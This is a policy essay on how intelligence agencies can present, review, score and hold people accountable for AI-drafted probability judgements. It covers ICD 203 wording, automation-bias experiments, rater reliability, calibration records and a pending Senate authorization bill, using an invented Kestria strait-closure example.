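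Dreslin and Baweja found similar uncertainty in the wider literature. They cite a 2025 experiment by Mandeep Dhami and colleagues that compared probability words with visual displays in intelligence analysis. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words, but interpreted every format inconsistently. Other studies in the review found that novices slowed down and thought more analytically when an AI's uncertainty was clear to them, and that people relied on AI more, but less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain. Dreslin and Baweja planned to interview analysts at four national laboratories and show them AI output with uncertainty in different forms, but they had not begun the interviews when they published the review in July 2025, so it contains no new data.

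None of these experiments tested how people respond to the same AI estimate written as "likely", "78%" and "likely (78%)". The evidence that numbers make officials cautious comes from human analysts' estimates, and the evidence on how people react to AI uncertainty comes mostly from verbal hedges and visual cues. Applying either to "likely (78%)" in an AI draft requires guessing how the two sets of findings would combine.

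### Experience and labels

How far people rely on AI also depends on what they know about it. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden planes. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

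The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not its limits. Because the advice was often correct, switching was sometimes the right choice. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. Experience seems to have made them better at choosing when to follow the advice.

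Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all the rounds it counted, including those with correct advice. West Point's teaching about AI may have helped the cadets, but the experiment cannot show that. The cadets had volunteered, answered three years after the public did, and were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%.

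The paper reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public, far more than automation bias. These figures are probably much too high, because the paper seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. It describes counting only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, 44% of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 rounds with advice in total, and the paper counts 516. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580, and the paper counts 1,592. If rounds with agreement are included, someone who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms.

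Half of the advisers were labelled as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and the others as still in testing. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds with the first label and 4.6% with the second, although the advice was equally likely to be wrong with either label. The paper treats this difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is sensible in real life, but the cadets relied on the label without getting better advice, and an analyst could do the same with a notice that an agency has approved its AI tool.

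### What British officials wanted to know

In most of these experiments, people take the role of the analyst who receives AI advice. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) looks at the senior officials who read the finished assessment. The study comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the prime minister and other ministers, commissioned it with GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

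Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an invented threat to an election. The intelligence in the exercise included output from a fictional but technically plausible AI system that sorted material into categories.

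The officials scrutinised AI-based intelligence much more than they usually scrutinised other sources. They generally trusted AI more to detect events than to explain what caused them. In the Kestrian case, they might accept an AI's report that fuel trucks had arrived but doubt its explanation of why Kestria had sent them. They were willing to start an investigation based on AI findings, but not to make a high-stakes decision based on those findings alone. None of them were comfortable with a model whose reasoning they could not interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that did not depend on AI.

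That is a sensible request, provided the other sources do not trace back to the same origin.

More technical detail did not help everyone. A few officials asked how the model had been trained and tested, and those with technical knowledge then dominated the discussion. One of the others admitted, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore made six recommendations:

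- The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment should write guidance on uncertainty in AI-based intelligence, including standard terms and a threshold for telling readers that AI contributed.
- Assessments should be clear to readers without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request.
- The UK's Intelligence Assessment Academy should find out what training analysts need.
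- Decision-makers and their staff should have basic training in AI and how agencies test it.
- Experts should offer short briefings just before major decisions that depend on AI.
- The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis.

The study also proposes that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and consistency, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence". This rating would help determine both the likelihood word and the statement of analytical confidence. It would spare readers the technical detail, but it could also blur likelihood and confidence, which the standards keep separate. If a tool is known to be overconfident, analysts have good reason to lower an estimate of 78%. Having hardly any record for the tool is a reason to be less confident in the judgement, but not to think the event less likely.

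The exercise was small and had no comparison group, and the officials knew that researchers were watching. It took place nearly three years ago, before most people had used current AI systems at work. According to the study, officials will probably demand less assurance as AI becomes familiar. The exercise did not compare verbal with numerical estimates, and it used a classifier instead of a system that forecasts or drafts.

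Even so, the results suggest that the two errors may occur at different points. Officials who know that a judgement came from AI may reject good intelligence. An analyst approving drafts against a deadline has more reason to accept bad ones, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship showed. Officials who do not know that AI was used cannot scrutinise its judgements as they usually would.

### Does official wording look like human review?

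Before a reader sees an assessment in the standard form, an analyst has usually written it and others have reviewed it. The phrase "We assess with moderate confidence" has therefore been a fairly good sign that people had weighed the evidence. An AI tool can produce the phrase in seconds. If readers still treat it as a sign of review, AI tools that follow the analytic standards could increase automation bias, even though the standards exist to make judgements more reliable.

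The danger may be greatest for a hurried reviewer, who has little incentive to question a draft that already reads like a finished assessment. In *Judgment Under tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that platforms rewarding speed and legibility can make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that the pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error. This related argument is about digital systems in general, not AI in particular.

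Some indirect evidence suggests that readers respond to signs of quality. The cadets followed advice with the "extensive testing" label more often, and people trusted longer explanations more. But one study that Dreslin and Baweja review found that AI certificates increased trust among novices and could reduce it among experts, who may see them as superficial marketing. Experienced analysts might likewise distrust an AI draft that sounds too official.

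None of the studies here tests official wording directly, but an agency could do so. Analysts would review short AI drafts about invented countries, each with its source reports. Half of the drafts would contain a planted error, such as a claim that no report supports or a likelihood that is clearly too high. The facts and citations would stay the same while the researchers varied three features at random:

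| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Style | ICD 203's layout and phrasing; ordinary chatbot prose |
| Likelihood | "likely"; "78%"; "likely (78%)" |
| Notice | none; "AI draft, not reviewed"; "AI draft, reviewed by an analyst" |

The researchers would record how many wrong drafts the analysts approved, how many sound ones they rejected and how many sources they opened. Analysts would give their own probability before and after reading each draft and say what number they took "likely" to mean, so the researchers could tell reliance from misreading. At the end, the analysts would estimate the chance that a person had checked each draft before they received it.

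If official wording suggests to analysts that a human has reviewed a draft, they will probably give higher estimates for drafts in ICD 203's style than for drafts in other styles, and approve more of the errors in them, when the drafts carry no notice. A clear "not reviewed" notice should then shrink the difference. If the notice also makes analysts reject more sound drafts, it only replaces mistaken approvals with mistaken rejections.

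The experiment could be fairly small. If analysts, like the cadets, accept about 8% of wrong output in the plain style, the researchers would need about 255 judgements of wrong drafts in each style for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 16%. Eighty-five analysts could provide these by each reviewing three wrong drafts in each style, along with the same number of sound ones. Testing whether the effect differs between "likely" and "78%" would take several times as many judgements.

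## Who answers for an AI-drafted judgement, and can it be scored?

When an analyst approves an AI draft, its judgements become the agency's own. Suppose the analyst approves a draft judgement that a Kestrian missile test is likely, and no test takes place. An overseer can ask whether the analyst followed the analytic standards and whether the estimate was good. Overseers can judge people by how they reached a conclusion (process accountability) or by how it turned out (outcome accountability).

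In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who later led the Good Judgment Project, considered holding analysts accountable for their process and for their outcomes. Process accountability protects an analyst who reasoned well but was unlucky, though people can follow the rules without thinking any harder. Outcome accountability rewards accuracy, but a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, because an event with a 78% chance fails to happen 22% of the time.

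Tetlock and Mellers warned of "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame agencies for missing one threat and then for exaggerating the next. American agencies failed to prevent the September 2001 attacks, and a year later they wrongly concluded that Iraq had active weapons programmes. Tetlock and Mellers wanted political opponents to agree in advance on measures of accuracy, which agencies could also use to test their hiring, training and incentives. The United States has instead built a system that mostly checks process rather than accuracy.

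### How agencies evaluate assessments now

The 2004 intelligence reform law required ODNI to make a person or office responsible for the objectivity and tradecraft of finished intelligence. Agencies review their own products against ICD 203, and ODNI's Analytic Integrity and Standards group developed a common rating scale for evaluators. Analysts can also complain to the analytic ombuds.

The rating scale is not public, but Tim van Gelder of the SWARM Project, an academic team that studied reasoning in intelligence, describes a 26-page version from November 2015. Evaluators rate a product on each of the nine tradecraft standards, usually as poor (0), fair (1), good (2) or excellent (3), and add written comments. Two raters assess the product and agree on a rating, a third checks their work, and the results go into a database.

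The eighth standard, the only one that mentions accuracy, has different levels: "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned". These labels appear to describe how an analyst states a judgement, not whether it proved right. Evaluators who rate a product soon after publication can hardly assess whether its judgements were right, because the outcome is still unknown. Accuracy therefore goes untested unless somebody checks the judgements later.

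The ombuds has a different limitation in that it relies on complaints. An analyst whose manager presses for a higher estimate can complain, but if the manager changes an AI tool's standing instructions to favour a conclusion, the analysts who use the tool may not notice. ODNI's directive on AI, ICD 505, partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up procedures for reporting misuse of AI, including anonymous complaints where appropriate.

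### Whether raters agree

A rating is useful only if another competent rater would give roughly the same one. Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested this in *Better Together* (2019). Fifteen people used criteria based on ICD 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual raters agreed poorly, even after training. Averaging ratings across several people made them much more reliable, and the researchers recommended at least three raters for each product.

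A standard formula explains the gain. Let r be the reliability of one rater, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between reports. If raters make independent errors, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The values in this table are illustrations, not results from the study.

| One rater | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
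| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

ODNI's procedure also involves three people, but two of them discuss the product before agreeing on a rating. If one persuades the other, they may share an error that averaging independent ratings would have reduced. Van Gelder is cautiously optimistic about the procedure but points out that outsiders don't know how reliable it is on real intelligence products.

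Raters can also agree because they make the same mistake. In a discussion after the 2019 study, participants said the scale encouraged "box-ticking", especially when a rater was tired or bored. To judge whether a report separates information from assumptions, a rater has to work out what the assumptions are. It is much easier to count the sentences that begin "we assume" and give more points for a higher count.

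The scale has other problems that would affect any score built from it. The first standard combines the description of sources with the description of methods, so a report can do one well and omit the other. The fourth and sixth overlap, because a good argument for one explanation usually requires weighing the alternatives. Van Gelder does not know whether ODNI adds up the ratings, but the maximum total would be 24, since the accuracy standard has no numbers. A report with the lowest mark for logic and top marks for everything else would then score 21, or 88%. Mark Burgman, another member of the team, has argued for rules instead, such as a minimum rating for reasoning that a report must meet regardless of its other strengths.

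Some evidence supports the scale. In a 2018 study, ratings made with it broadly matched the SWARM researchers' own judgements of quality. But those judgements were a substitute for an objective measure, which nobody has, and neither study compared the ratings with what later happened.

### Does following the rules make judgements more accurate?

There appears to be no published study of whether products that score well against ICD 203 are more accurate. Some of the standards plausibly help. An analyst who has to consider alternatives may notice contrary evidence, and the Good Judgment Project's training in probability reduced overconfidence, although it taught people to forecast rather than to write compliant reports.

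A test of another official method shows that a sensible procedure doesn't guarantee a better estimate. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared analysts trained to use the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which requires them to compare each piece of evidence with several explanations, with untrained colleagues. The analysts who used the method were slightly less accurate. Adjusting the analysts' probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across analysts, improved accuracy substantially. The experiment covered only one technique and one task, so it does not show that ICD 203 fails.

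Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner came closer to testing finished intelligence in 2018. They compared analytic reports with a prediction market run inside the US intelligence community, and the market did better. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so the researchers had to ask readers what probabilities the reports implied. Mandel replied that it was too soon to conclude the market was more accurate, because an error could have come from the report's author or from the reader who supplied the number.

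ODNI already has a database of ratings of analytic products. It could compare the judgements in those products with what happened, and check whether higher-rated products have lower Brier scores. To do this properly, it would need the analysts' own probabilities, recorded when they made each judgement.

### An AI draft that passes every check

Agencies have a practical reason to test whether AI drafts comply with the standards, since one tool may write for thousands of analysts. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from an Air Force intelligence unit about how to verify that language models meet ICD 203's requirements on objectivity, political independence and sourcing. The unit is concerned that models invent sources and give different answers to identical questions. The unit offers no method or results.

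*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, turns the standards on assumptions and alternatives into more specific requirements that an agency could test (McMahon, 2024). McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst, gives the example of a surveillance team that reports an espionage suspect driving through red lights, going the wrong way down a one-way street and then stopping at the roadside. An AI tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has presented an inference as a fact. It should report what the team saw, then state separately that the behaviour may indicate an attempt to avoid surveillance, with a source for that interpretation.

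McMahon also thinks a tool should revise its findings consistently. If a later report shows that the suspect was not driving, the claim about avoiding surveillance should disappear from the whole draft. An agency could test this by adding such a report and searching the new draft for conclusions that still depend on the old claim.

Software can check some of the requirements cheaply, but only up to a point.

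| Requirement | What software can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use a lexicon term | The term matches the recorded number | Whether the number is any good |
| Separate likelihood from confidence | No sentence contains both | Whether the evidence merits "moderate" |
| State assumptions | The draft labels some sentences as assumptions | Whether it missed the crucial one |
| Consider alternatives | The draft includes another explanation | Whether that explanation is a serious rival |

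The gap matters most if a developer uses compliance scores to train the tool. If raters give more points for visible labels, the tool will learn to add labels, whether or not its reasoning improves. Suppose it calls 100 events "likely", which the standards define as a 55–80% chance, and only 45 happen. Every draft could still earn an excellent rating for uncertainty, because each one uses a prescribed term, lists gaps in the evidence and names indicators to watch.

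An agency could test how much its raters respond to form by giving them pairs of drafts with the same evidence and layout. One draft in each pair would contain a planted fault, such as an absurd alternative or a likelihood that contradicts the sources. If raters score both drafts similarly, the agency should not train a tool on their ratings.

The same test would be worth running on AI raters. The CIA plans to have AI compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and a model can apply a long checklist without fatigue. It may also give a draft almost the same rating every time, which would look like excellent reliability. But ten runs of one model are not independent in the way ten separate raters are, because if the model overlooks a missing assumption once, it may overlook it in all ten.

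### Keeping score over thousands of judgements

Storing numeric estimates makes outcome accountability possible. For each judgement, the agency would record the probability, the exact question, its closing date and eventually the outcome. It could then calculate Brier scores and check calibration by tool, subject or office. If it stored only "likely", an estimate of 56% would receive the same score as one of 79%.

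A large record is necessary because luck has a big effect on a small one. The table assumes independent events, each with a 78% probability.

| Number of resolved estimates | 95% margin of error for the share that happen |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points |
| 100 | ±8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

AI makes it much easier to build such a record, because an AI tool could answer as many questions in a day as the Canadian unit did in six years. An agency could also test the tool by having it forecast events that no assessment covers. The agency would still have to wait for the outcomes, and events that resolve quickly may be easier to predict than the ones its customers ask about. Forecasts of related events also tend to be right or wrong together, so the true margins would be wider than those in the table.

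Three problems could make the record misleading. The most obvious is that the tool changes. An agency with 3,000 resolved estimates, spread evenly over ten levels of probability, would have 300 at each level. If they all came from one model, the margin of error at one of those levels, 78%, would be about 5 points. If the vendor had released six versions and each had produced an equal share, there would be only 50 estimates per version at each level, and the margin would grow to about 11 points.

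The agency could pool the versions' results if they performed alike, but it can't assume they do. Answers to old questions can leak into a test, so the cleanest test is to run both versions on unresolved questions for several months before switching. ODNI requires agencies to test their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, either continuously or at intervals they choose. Agencies must also give notice, usually at least 30 days ahead, of changes that could seriously affect another agency's work, but a modest loss of calibration might not qualify.

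Vague predictions leave too much to the person who judges the outcome. Suppose a tool calls 100 developments likely. The outcome is clear for 80 of them, and 60 of those happened. The other 20 are predictions such as "relations will deteriorate". The success rate is 80% if the judge counts all 20 as having happened and 60% if the judge counts none. Both figures are inside the band for "likely", so the agency could not tell whether the tool was cautious or close to overconfident. The agency should therefore write down in advance what would count as each development happening, and have someone who has not seen the estimate judge whether it did.

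The agency can also distort the record by scoring only what it publishes. Suppose a tool gives a 78% chance to each of 200 events and 130 of them happen, or 65%, so the tool is overconfident. Analysts with other evidence discard 60 of the estimates, including 10 for events that did happen. Of the 140 events in the published estimates, 120 happened, or 86%, so the tool now looks underconfident. An official who raised its probabilities to match would make it worse. The record has to include the estimates that analysts rejected.

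To measure the analysts' contribution, an agency would need three estimates for each judgement: the analyst's before seeing the tool's, the tool's, and the one the agency approved. If approved estimates consistently score better than the tool's, human review is improving accuracy. If they score worse, analysts are overruling the tool too often or for bad reasons.

Even a complete record needs some interpretation, because a warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a government learns that Kestria will probably test a missile and persuades Kestria not to. The forecast was useful, but it scores badly because no test took place. Agencies can mark such cases, but they should do so under a rule written beforehand. Otherwise, they may count every missed forecast as a successful warning.

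No intelligence agency has published an accuracy record for an AI tool that its analysts use. Agencies may keep such records in secret, but legislators and the public have no figures to examine.

### Who is responsible on paper

Under ICD 505, intelligence personnel "remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" that they derive from AI. ODNI also requires that they be able to challenge, reject or replace an AI tool's findings when appropriate. An analyst therefore has to answer to overseers for a judgement of "likely" even if an AI tool drafted it.

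The directive is less clear about which person is responsible. "Personnel" could mean the analyst who approved the draft, the reviewer who passed it or the official who bought the tool. Each agency must have a chief AI officer who oversees its AI from introduction to removal, and a process for identifying who is accountable when AI output is unexpected or inaccurate. ODNI leaves the agencies to design that process.

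Without clear rules, the blame will tend to fall on the analyst, the named person closest to the error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", where a person absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little power to control. An analyst can open a cited report and see that it does not support the draft, but has no way to discover that events the tool rates as 78% likely happen only 60% of the time, because this takes hundreds of cases.

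McMahon wants ICD 203 to include a passage about who is responsible for the analysis. Analysts who use generative AI would have to "rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. The rule would cover assessments and judgements but not the mass of data that AI sorts beforehand, since analysts often don't know where software has been used. McMahon also proposes a standing group to study how AI affects the standards, and an exercise in which experts imagine an intelligence failure caused by AI and work out how to prevent it.

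McMahon's wording would require analysts to have reasons of their own. It is less helpful for a numeric estimate from a tool with a proven record. If the tool is usually more accurate than the analyst, an analyst who insists on an independent estimate may replace a better one with a worse one. The requirement makes more sense as a duty to form a view first, compare it with the tool's and explain the final choice. McMahon cites studies of office workers who let AI's judgement replace their own, and that risk is a good reason to record the analyst's view before the tool's answer appears.

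A fairer division would hold people responsible for the failures they could have prevented. An agency could adopt this division to fill the gap that ICD 505 leaves.

| Failure | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| A cited report does not support the claim | The analyst who approved the draft, then the reviewer |
| The tool's estimates are badly calibrated | The officials who approved and monitor the tool |
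| An update changes the estimates and nobody retests | The agency's chief AI officer |
| A manager orders a different estimate without evidence | The manager |

### What the Senate bill would change

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S.4615, 2026) would put most of ICD 203 into law for all-source products. Much of the directive's "should" would become "shall", and products would have to express likelihood in "one of the sets of terms" that ICD 203 defines. The director of national intelligence and agency heads could add to the standards but not contradict them. ODNI could then no longer permit a percentage without a prescribed word unless Congress changed the law. Like the directive, the clause does not forbid adding a percentage to the word.

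Most products of 300 words or more, except the President's Daily Brief, would also need a section explaining their tradecraft, including their sourcing and uncertainty. This section could be valuable if an analyst wrote it after checking the evidence, but if an AI tool generated it, reviewers would have more text that they might mistake for human work.

The bill would require agencies to develop metrics for adherence to the standards, then use them to evaluate individuals, plan training and inform Congress about "analytic performance". Agencies would thus be describing performance with metrics that measure compliance. Accuracy is one of the standards, but the bill defines it as making the most accurate judgements possible with the available information, so an agency could satisfy Congress without ever scoring its judgements against outcomes. The evidence that single raters agree poorly is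 a reason to worry about using the metrics to evaluate individuals. When AI writes the draft, an analyst's compliance score may also reflect the software more than the analyst's own work.

The bill's standards do not mention AI. Its separate AI provisions are strictest about lethal targeting, meaning the choice of people or places to attack. Intelligence that could inform such targeting would have to carry a prominent label naming the AI system, its task and somebody who can answer questions about it. The director of national intelligence would also review how agencies use AI in this work, including where errors arise.

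An ordinary assessment of Kestria's intentions would get less attention. The bill would have officials study whether to mark intelligence that AI has generated or substantially changed, and review whether agencies' tests suit the systems they evaluate. New rules for AI agents would require logs of their actions, but the definition of an agent excludes systems that only produce information or advice for a person to act on, so a tool that only drafts text would probably not be covered. The bill's process for tracking AI incidents covers security breaches, not wrong judgements. A more relevant provision is a planned research programme on how AI could cause accidental escalation, including through analysis that neglects alternative explanations and uses too urgent for independent checking. Both recall the Chinese ship.

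The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, according to *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), from Senator Warner's office. The committee confirmed in its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that the section on standards "codifies" ICD 203. As of September, the latest action listed on LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was the filing of that report on 5 August. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, according to Vance's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026). The two chambers would have to agree on a text before any of this became law. Congress sometimes includes intelligence bills in the annual defence bill, as it did for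 fiscal year 2025, so the provisions could pass without a separate vote on S.4615.

### Vague words, numbers and blame

Critics of verbal estimates suspect that analysts like them because they are hard to prove wrong. After writing "serious possibility", for example, Kent's colleagues could have claimed success whatever happened in Yugoslavia. The modern lexicon leaves less room for this, but an analyst who wrote "likely" can still say afterwards that it meant almost 80%, or barely more than even, unless they recorded a number at the time.

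Analysts, however, reasonably fear that exact percentages will be used against them. Suppose an analyst makes 20 independent, perfectly calibrated judgements at 78%. On average, four or five of the events will not happen, and the chance that at least one fails is over 99%. A hostile legislator can read out a failed forecast, with its exact percentage, and ignore the rest. "Likely" would be just as wrong in that case, but "78%" is easier to turn into a headline.

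A long record is the best defence against this kind of attack, because the agency can show that about 78% of such events do happen. It protects a tool or a large office much better than a single analyst, because a record of only 25 resolved judgements would have a margin of error of 16 percentage points. Agencies should therefore be slow to use accuracy scores in personnel decisions. They could publish totals for an office or tool and use individual scores for private feedback. The Brier score rewards analysts for reporting what they believe, so the temptation to move their estimates towards 50% comes from how managers and politicians treat the misses.

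Political pressure is harder to deal with. An official who wants a stronger warning can argue for a few more percentage points, but rerunning an AI tool is an easier way to get them. If the tool's answers average 78% with a standard deviation of five points, about a third of runs will exceed 80%. An official who runs it ten times has a 98% chance of getting at least one such answer. The official can then call the test "very likely" without changing any evidence, and only a record of every run would reveal it.

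Politics can also affect process rules. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a decision such as the CIA director's order to retract or revise 19 products corrects bias or introduces it, especially when trained raters often disagree about the same report. Accuracy scores would not settle every such dispute, but neither side could change a probability the agency recorded before the outcome was known.

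The fear of unfair blame is a good reason to restrict who sees individual scores and how managers use them, but a weak reason not to record the numbers. An agency can store an estimate without printing it in the finished report, as Barnes's unit in Canada did for years.

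## What form should an AI draft use?

An awkward estimate tests the formats better than an easy one. Suppose Kestria threatens to close the Varn Strait, an invented shipping lane, during a dispute with its neighbours. On 1 March an analyst asks an AI tool how likely Kestria is to close the strait within 90 days, or by 30 May. The tool runs the question ten times. Its estimates average 22% and range from 12% to 30%.

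Under ICD 203, 22% is "unlikely" (20–45%), but the lower runs fall in the "very unlikely" band (5–20%). A range of 18 points over ten runs suggests a standard deviation of about six points. With that much variation, more than a third of single runs would fall below 20%, and there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that the tool's long-run average is below 20%. On the NATO scale, "unlikely" (10–40%) covers all ten runs. On the British Yardstick, 22% falls in a gap between two terms.

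### One judgement, four formats

The draft could give the judgement in any of these forms:

1. The word alone: "Kestria is unlikely to close the Varn Strait to commercial shipping by 30 May."
2. The number alone: "There is a 22% chance that Kestria will close the Varn Strait to commercial shipping by 30 May."
3. The word with the number beside it: "Kestria is unlikely (22%) to close the Varn Strait to commercial shipping by 30 May."
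4. The word in the published text, with a linked record: the first sentence again, followed by a link to an entry like the one below.

| Field | Entry in the linked record |
|---|---|
| Question | Will Kestrian action hold traffic below five commercial ships a day for three days running, by 30 May? |
| Estimate | 22%, the average of ten runs |
| Variation | Repeated estimates ranged from 12% to 30% |
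| Term | "Unlikely" in ICD 203; some runs fell in "very unlikely" |
| Reasons for a closure | Kestria has moved minelayers to the nearest port |
| Reasons against | Kestria's own oil exports use the strait, and it did not carry out two earlier threats |
| Sources | Two satellite reports, one intercepted message and one diplomatic report, each with the relevant passage |
| Tool's past results | 31 of 140 events (22%) happened when the tool gave estimates of 15–30% |
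| Analyst's estimate before seeing the tool's | 30% |

The next table applies the same five tests to each format.

| Test | Word alone | Number alone | Word and number | Word with linked record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it comply with ICD 203? | Yes | No | Probably | Yes |
| Does the reader recover 22%? | Only by luck | Yes | Yes | Only by opening the record |
| Can the agency score it? | Only after giving "unlikely" a value | Yes | Yes | Yes, against a written question |
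| What can an overseer check in ten minutes? | That the word is on the list | Almost nothing | That the word and number match | The main reasons and sources |
| Does it claim too much precision? | Slightly, at the edge of the band | Yes | Yes | No, if the record explains the range |

The third format is marked "probably" because the directive does not address adding a number to a prescribed word. The fourth format avoids that question in the published sentence, but if customers can open the record, an evaluator could reasonably treat it as part of the product. The record should therefore also use the prescribed term and keep any confidence level out of the sentence that gives the likelihood.

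Using the word alone happens to work well here for readers who don't know the official table, because in tests the public took "unlikely" to mean about 22%. A reader who knows the table and assumes the middle of the band would take it to mean 32.5%. If the estimate were 40%, the first reader would be off by about 18 percentage points and the second by 7.5.

The main weakness of the linked record is that most readers may never open it, just as most people with a link to ICD 203's table never did. A minister who doesn't follow the link learns no more than the word alone conveys. An agency that accepts the looser reading of the directive could provide the record, mostly for overseers, and also put the number beside the word, mostly for readers.

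Scoring a forecast requires a clear question as well as a stored number. If Kestria stops and searches every tanker for a week and traffic falls by half, two officials could disagree about whether it has "closed" the strait. Defining "closed" in the record before the outcome is known prevents this disagreement.

A record can also be too long to check. Ten runs might produce thousands of words of reasoning and cite 40 documents, and nobody will read all that before a morning deadline. The first screen should therefore contain little more than the table above. In ten minutes, a reviewer could open the satellite report on the minelayers and the intercepted message, confirm that each supports the draft, and see that the analyst's estimate was higher than the tool's.

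The right level of precision is hard to choose. "About 20%" would suit the variation between runs better than "22%", but 20% is the shared end point of two bands, so rounding would make it unclear which band's word to use. "Unlikely" is also slightly too definite, because it puts the chance at 20% or more and some runs gave lower figures. If the text gave "22% (12–30%)", many readers would take the range as the limits within which the true probability lies, when it measures only how much one tool's answers varied when it read the same reports.

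### Proposals for new kinds of product

Several reformers want to change the analytic product. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy organisation, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute held joint workshops in Canberra and Washington in November 2023 and February 2024. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) recommends updating ICD 203 to cover teams of people and machines, including how accountable analysts should be for what the AI does.

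The project suggests that when nobody can explain how a model reached its result, agencies could treat the AI as a source and rate its reliability on its past performance, as they do with human sources. People would also spot-check a random selection of its inputs. The entry for past results in the Varn Strait record is one such rating, and it depends on stored numbers.

SCSP also wants the required level of explanation to depend on the task. If a tool suggests ten possible causes of unrest, they need only be plausible, because an analyst will investigate them afterwards. This is sensible, as long as likelihoods from such an exercise do not appear in a finished assessment.

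Some workshop participants from private companies expected automated checks of sourcing and tradecraft to reduce the need for layers of management review. Reducing that review would add risk. Software can confirm that a draft uses "unlikely" correctly, but somebody should still read the source behind a central claim, as the near-boarding of the Chinese ship shows. Intelligence practitioners at the workshops were more cautious about letting customers question an AI that draws on finished assessments, and wanted its answers to meet the same standards as human writing. A chatbot would not meet those standards if it changed "unlikely" in the Varn Strait assessment to "little risk" when answering a minister.

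The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, written by people who build commercial intelligence programmes, makes a more radical proposal. It would replace the finished report as the main product with a searchable, auditable log of the analytic work behind it. Analysts would record how reliable they think each source is and how much weight it deserves. The system would store each judgement as the analyst made it, so that nobody could soften it later, and score it once the outcome was known. Conclusions would appear as calibrated numerical probabilities instead of verbal estimates.

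According to the essay, the system would let analysts measure their accuracy and trace an error to a particular source or weighting, but it would not automatically make them more accurate. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet demonstrated the approach over a long period. They leave judgement to human analysts because they do not trust a model's account of its own reasoning.

For an American agency, the proposal's preference for numbers over words conflicts with ICD 203. The agency could still adopt the log and print the term that ICD 203 prescribes.

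Continuous updating creates a less obvious problem. The essay compares analysts to traders who revalue their positions all day, with customers able to ask for the latest judgement at any time. Suppose the chance that Kestria closes the strait is the same every day and adds up to 22% over 90 days. If nothing happens for *t* days, the chance of a closure in the time left is:

1 − 0.78^((90 − t)/90)

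The estimate falls below 20% on the tenth day, and the display changes from "unlikely" to "very unlikely". After 45 days it is about 12%. It has fallen only because less time remains before the deadline, not because Kestria has become less dangerous. A reader could easily mistake the new wording for good news. A live product should therefore show the deadline beside the estimate and state whether new evidence or the passage of time caused each change.

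A separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief warns that very polished visuals, such as maps and dashboards, can convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. It notes that current standards have detailed rules for endnotes but little guidance on digital media. The article proposes showing uncertainty through overlays, pop-ups and other visual cues. It also proposes that the description of sources and methods include the AI's prompts and the reasons for choosing a model. A map that shades the Varn Strait red needs to show that a closure is unlikely. Pop-ups helped readers only slightly in the experiment with ICD 203's terms, so the likelihood should appear on the map itself.

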